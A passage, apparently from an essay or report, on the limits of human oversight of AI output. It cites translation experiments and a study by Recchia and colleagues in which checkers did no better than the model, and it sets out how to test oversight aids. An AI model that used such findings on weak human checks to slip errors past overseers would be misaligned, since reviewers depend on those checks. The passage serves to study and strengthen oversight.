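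In one respect, translation is harder for non-experts to oversee than code or legal advice. A manager who can't write code can still run the program, and a client can read a legal opinion even if they can't judge it, but a doctor who doesn't know Somali can get nothing from a page of it. Some of the failures in the translation experiments may therefore come from people being unable to read the text, rather than from a general weakness in human oversight. However, Recchia and colleagues' participants could read nearly everything they were given, had a search engine in the second experiment, and still did no better than the model they were checking.

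The most transferable lessons are about how to test oversight. An aid should lead to better decisions than either accepting everything or refusing everything, at a realistic error rate. The physicians' quality labels failed this test in the earlier example where an error was 50 times as bad as a wait, and Recchia and colleagues' participants did worse than people who copied the model. If people feel more confident after using an aid, that is not evidence that they make better decisions, even where their more confident answers are more often right. People who had no part in training the system should test a check on errors the current system makes in normal use, and test it again after each update.
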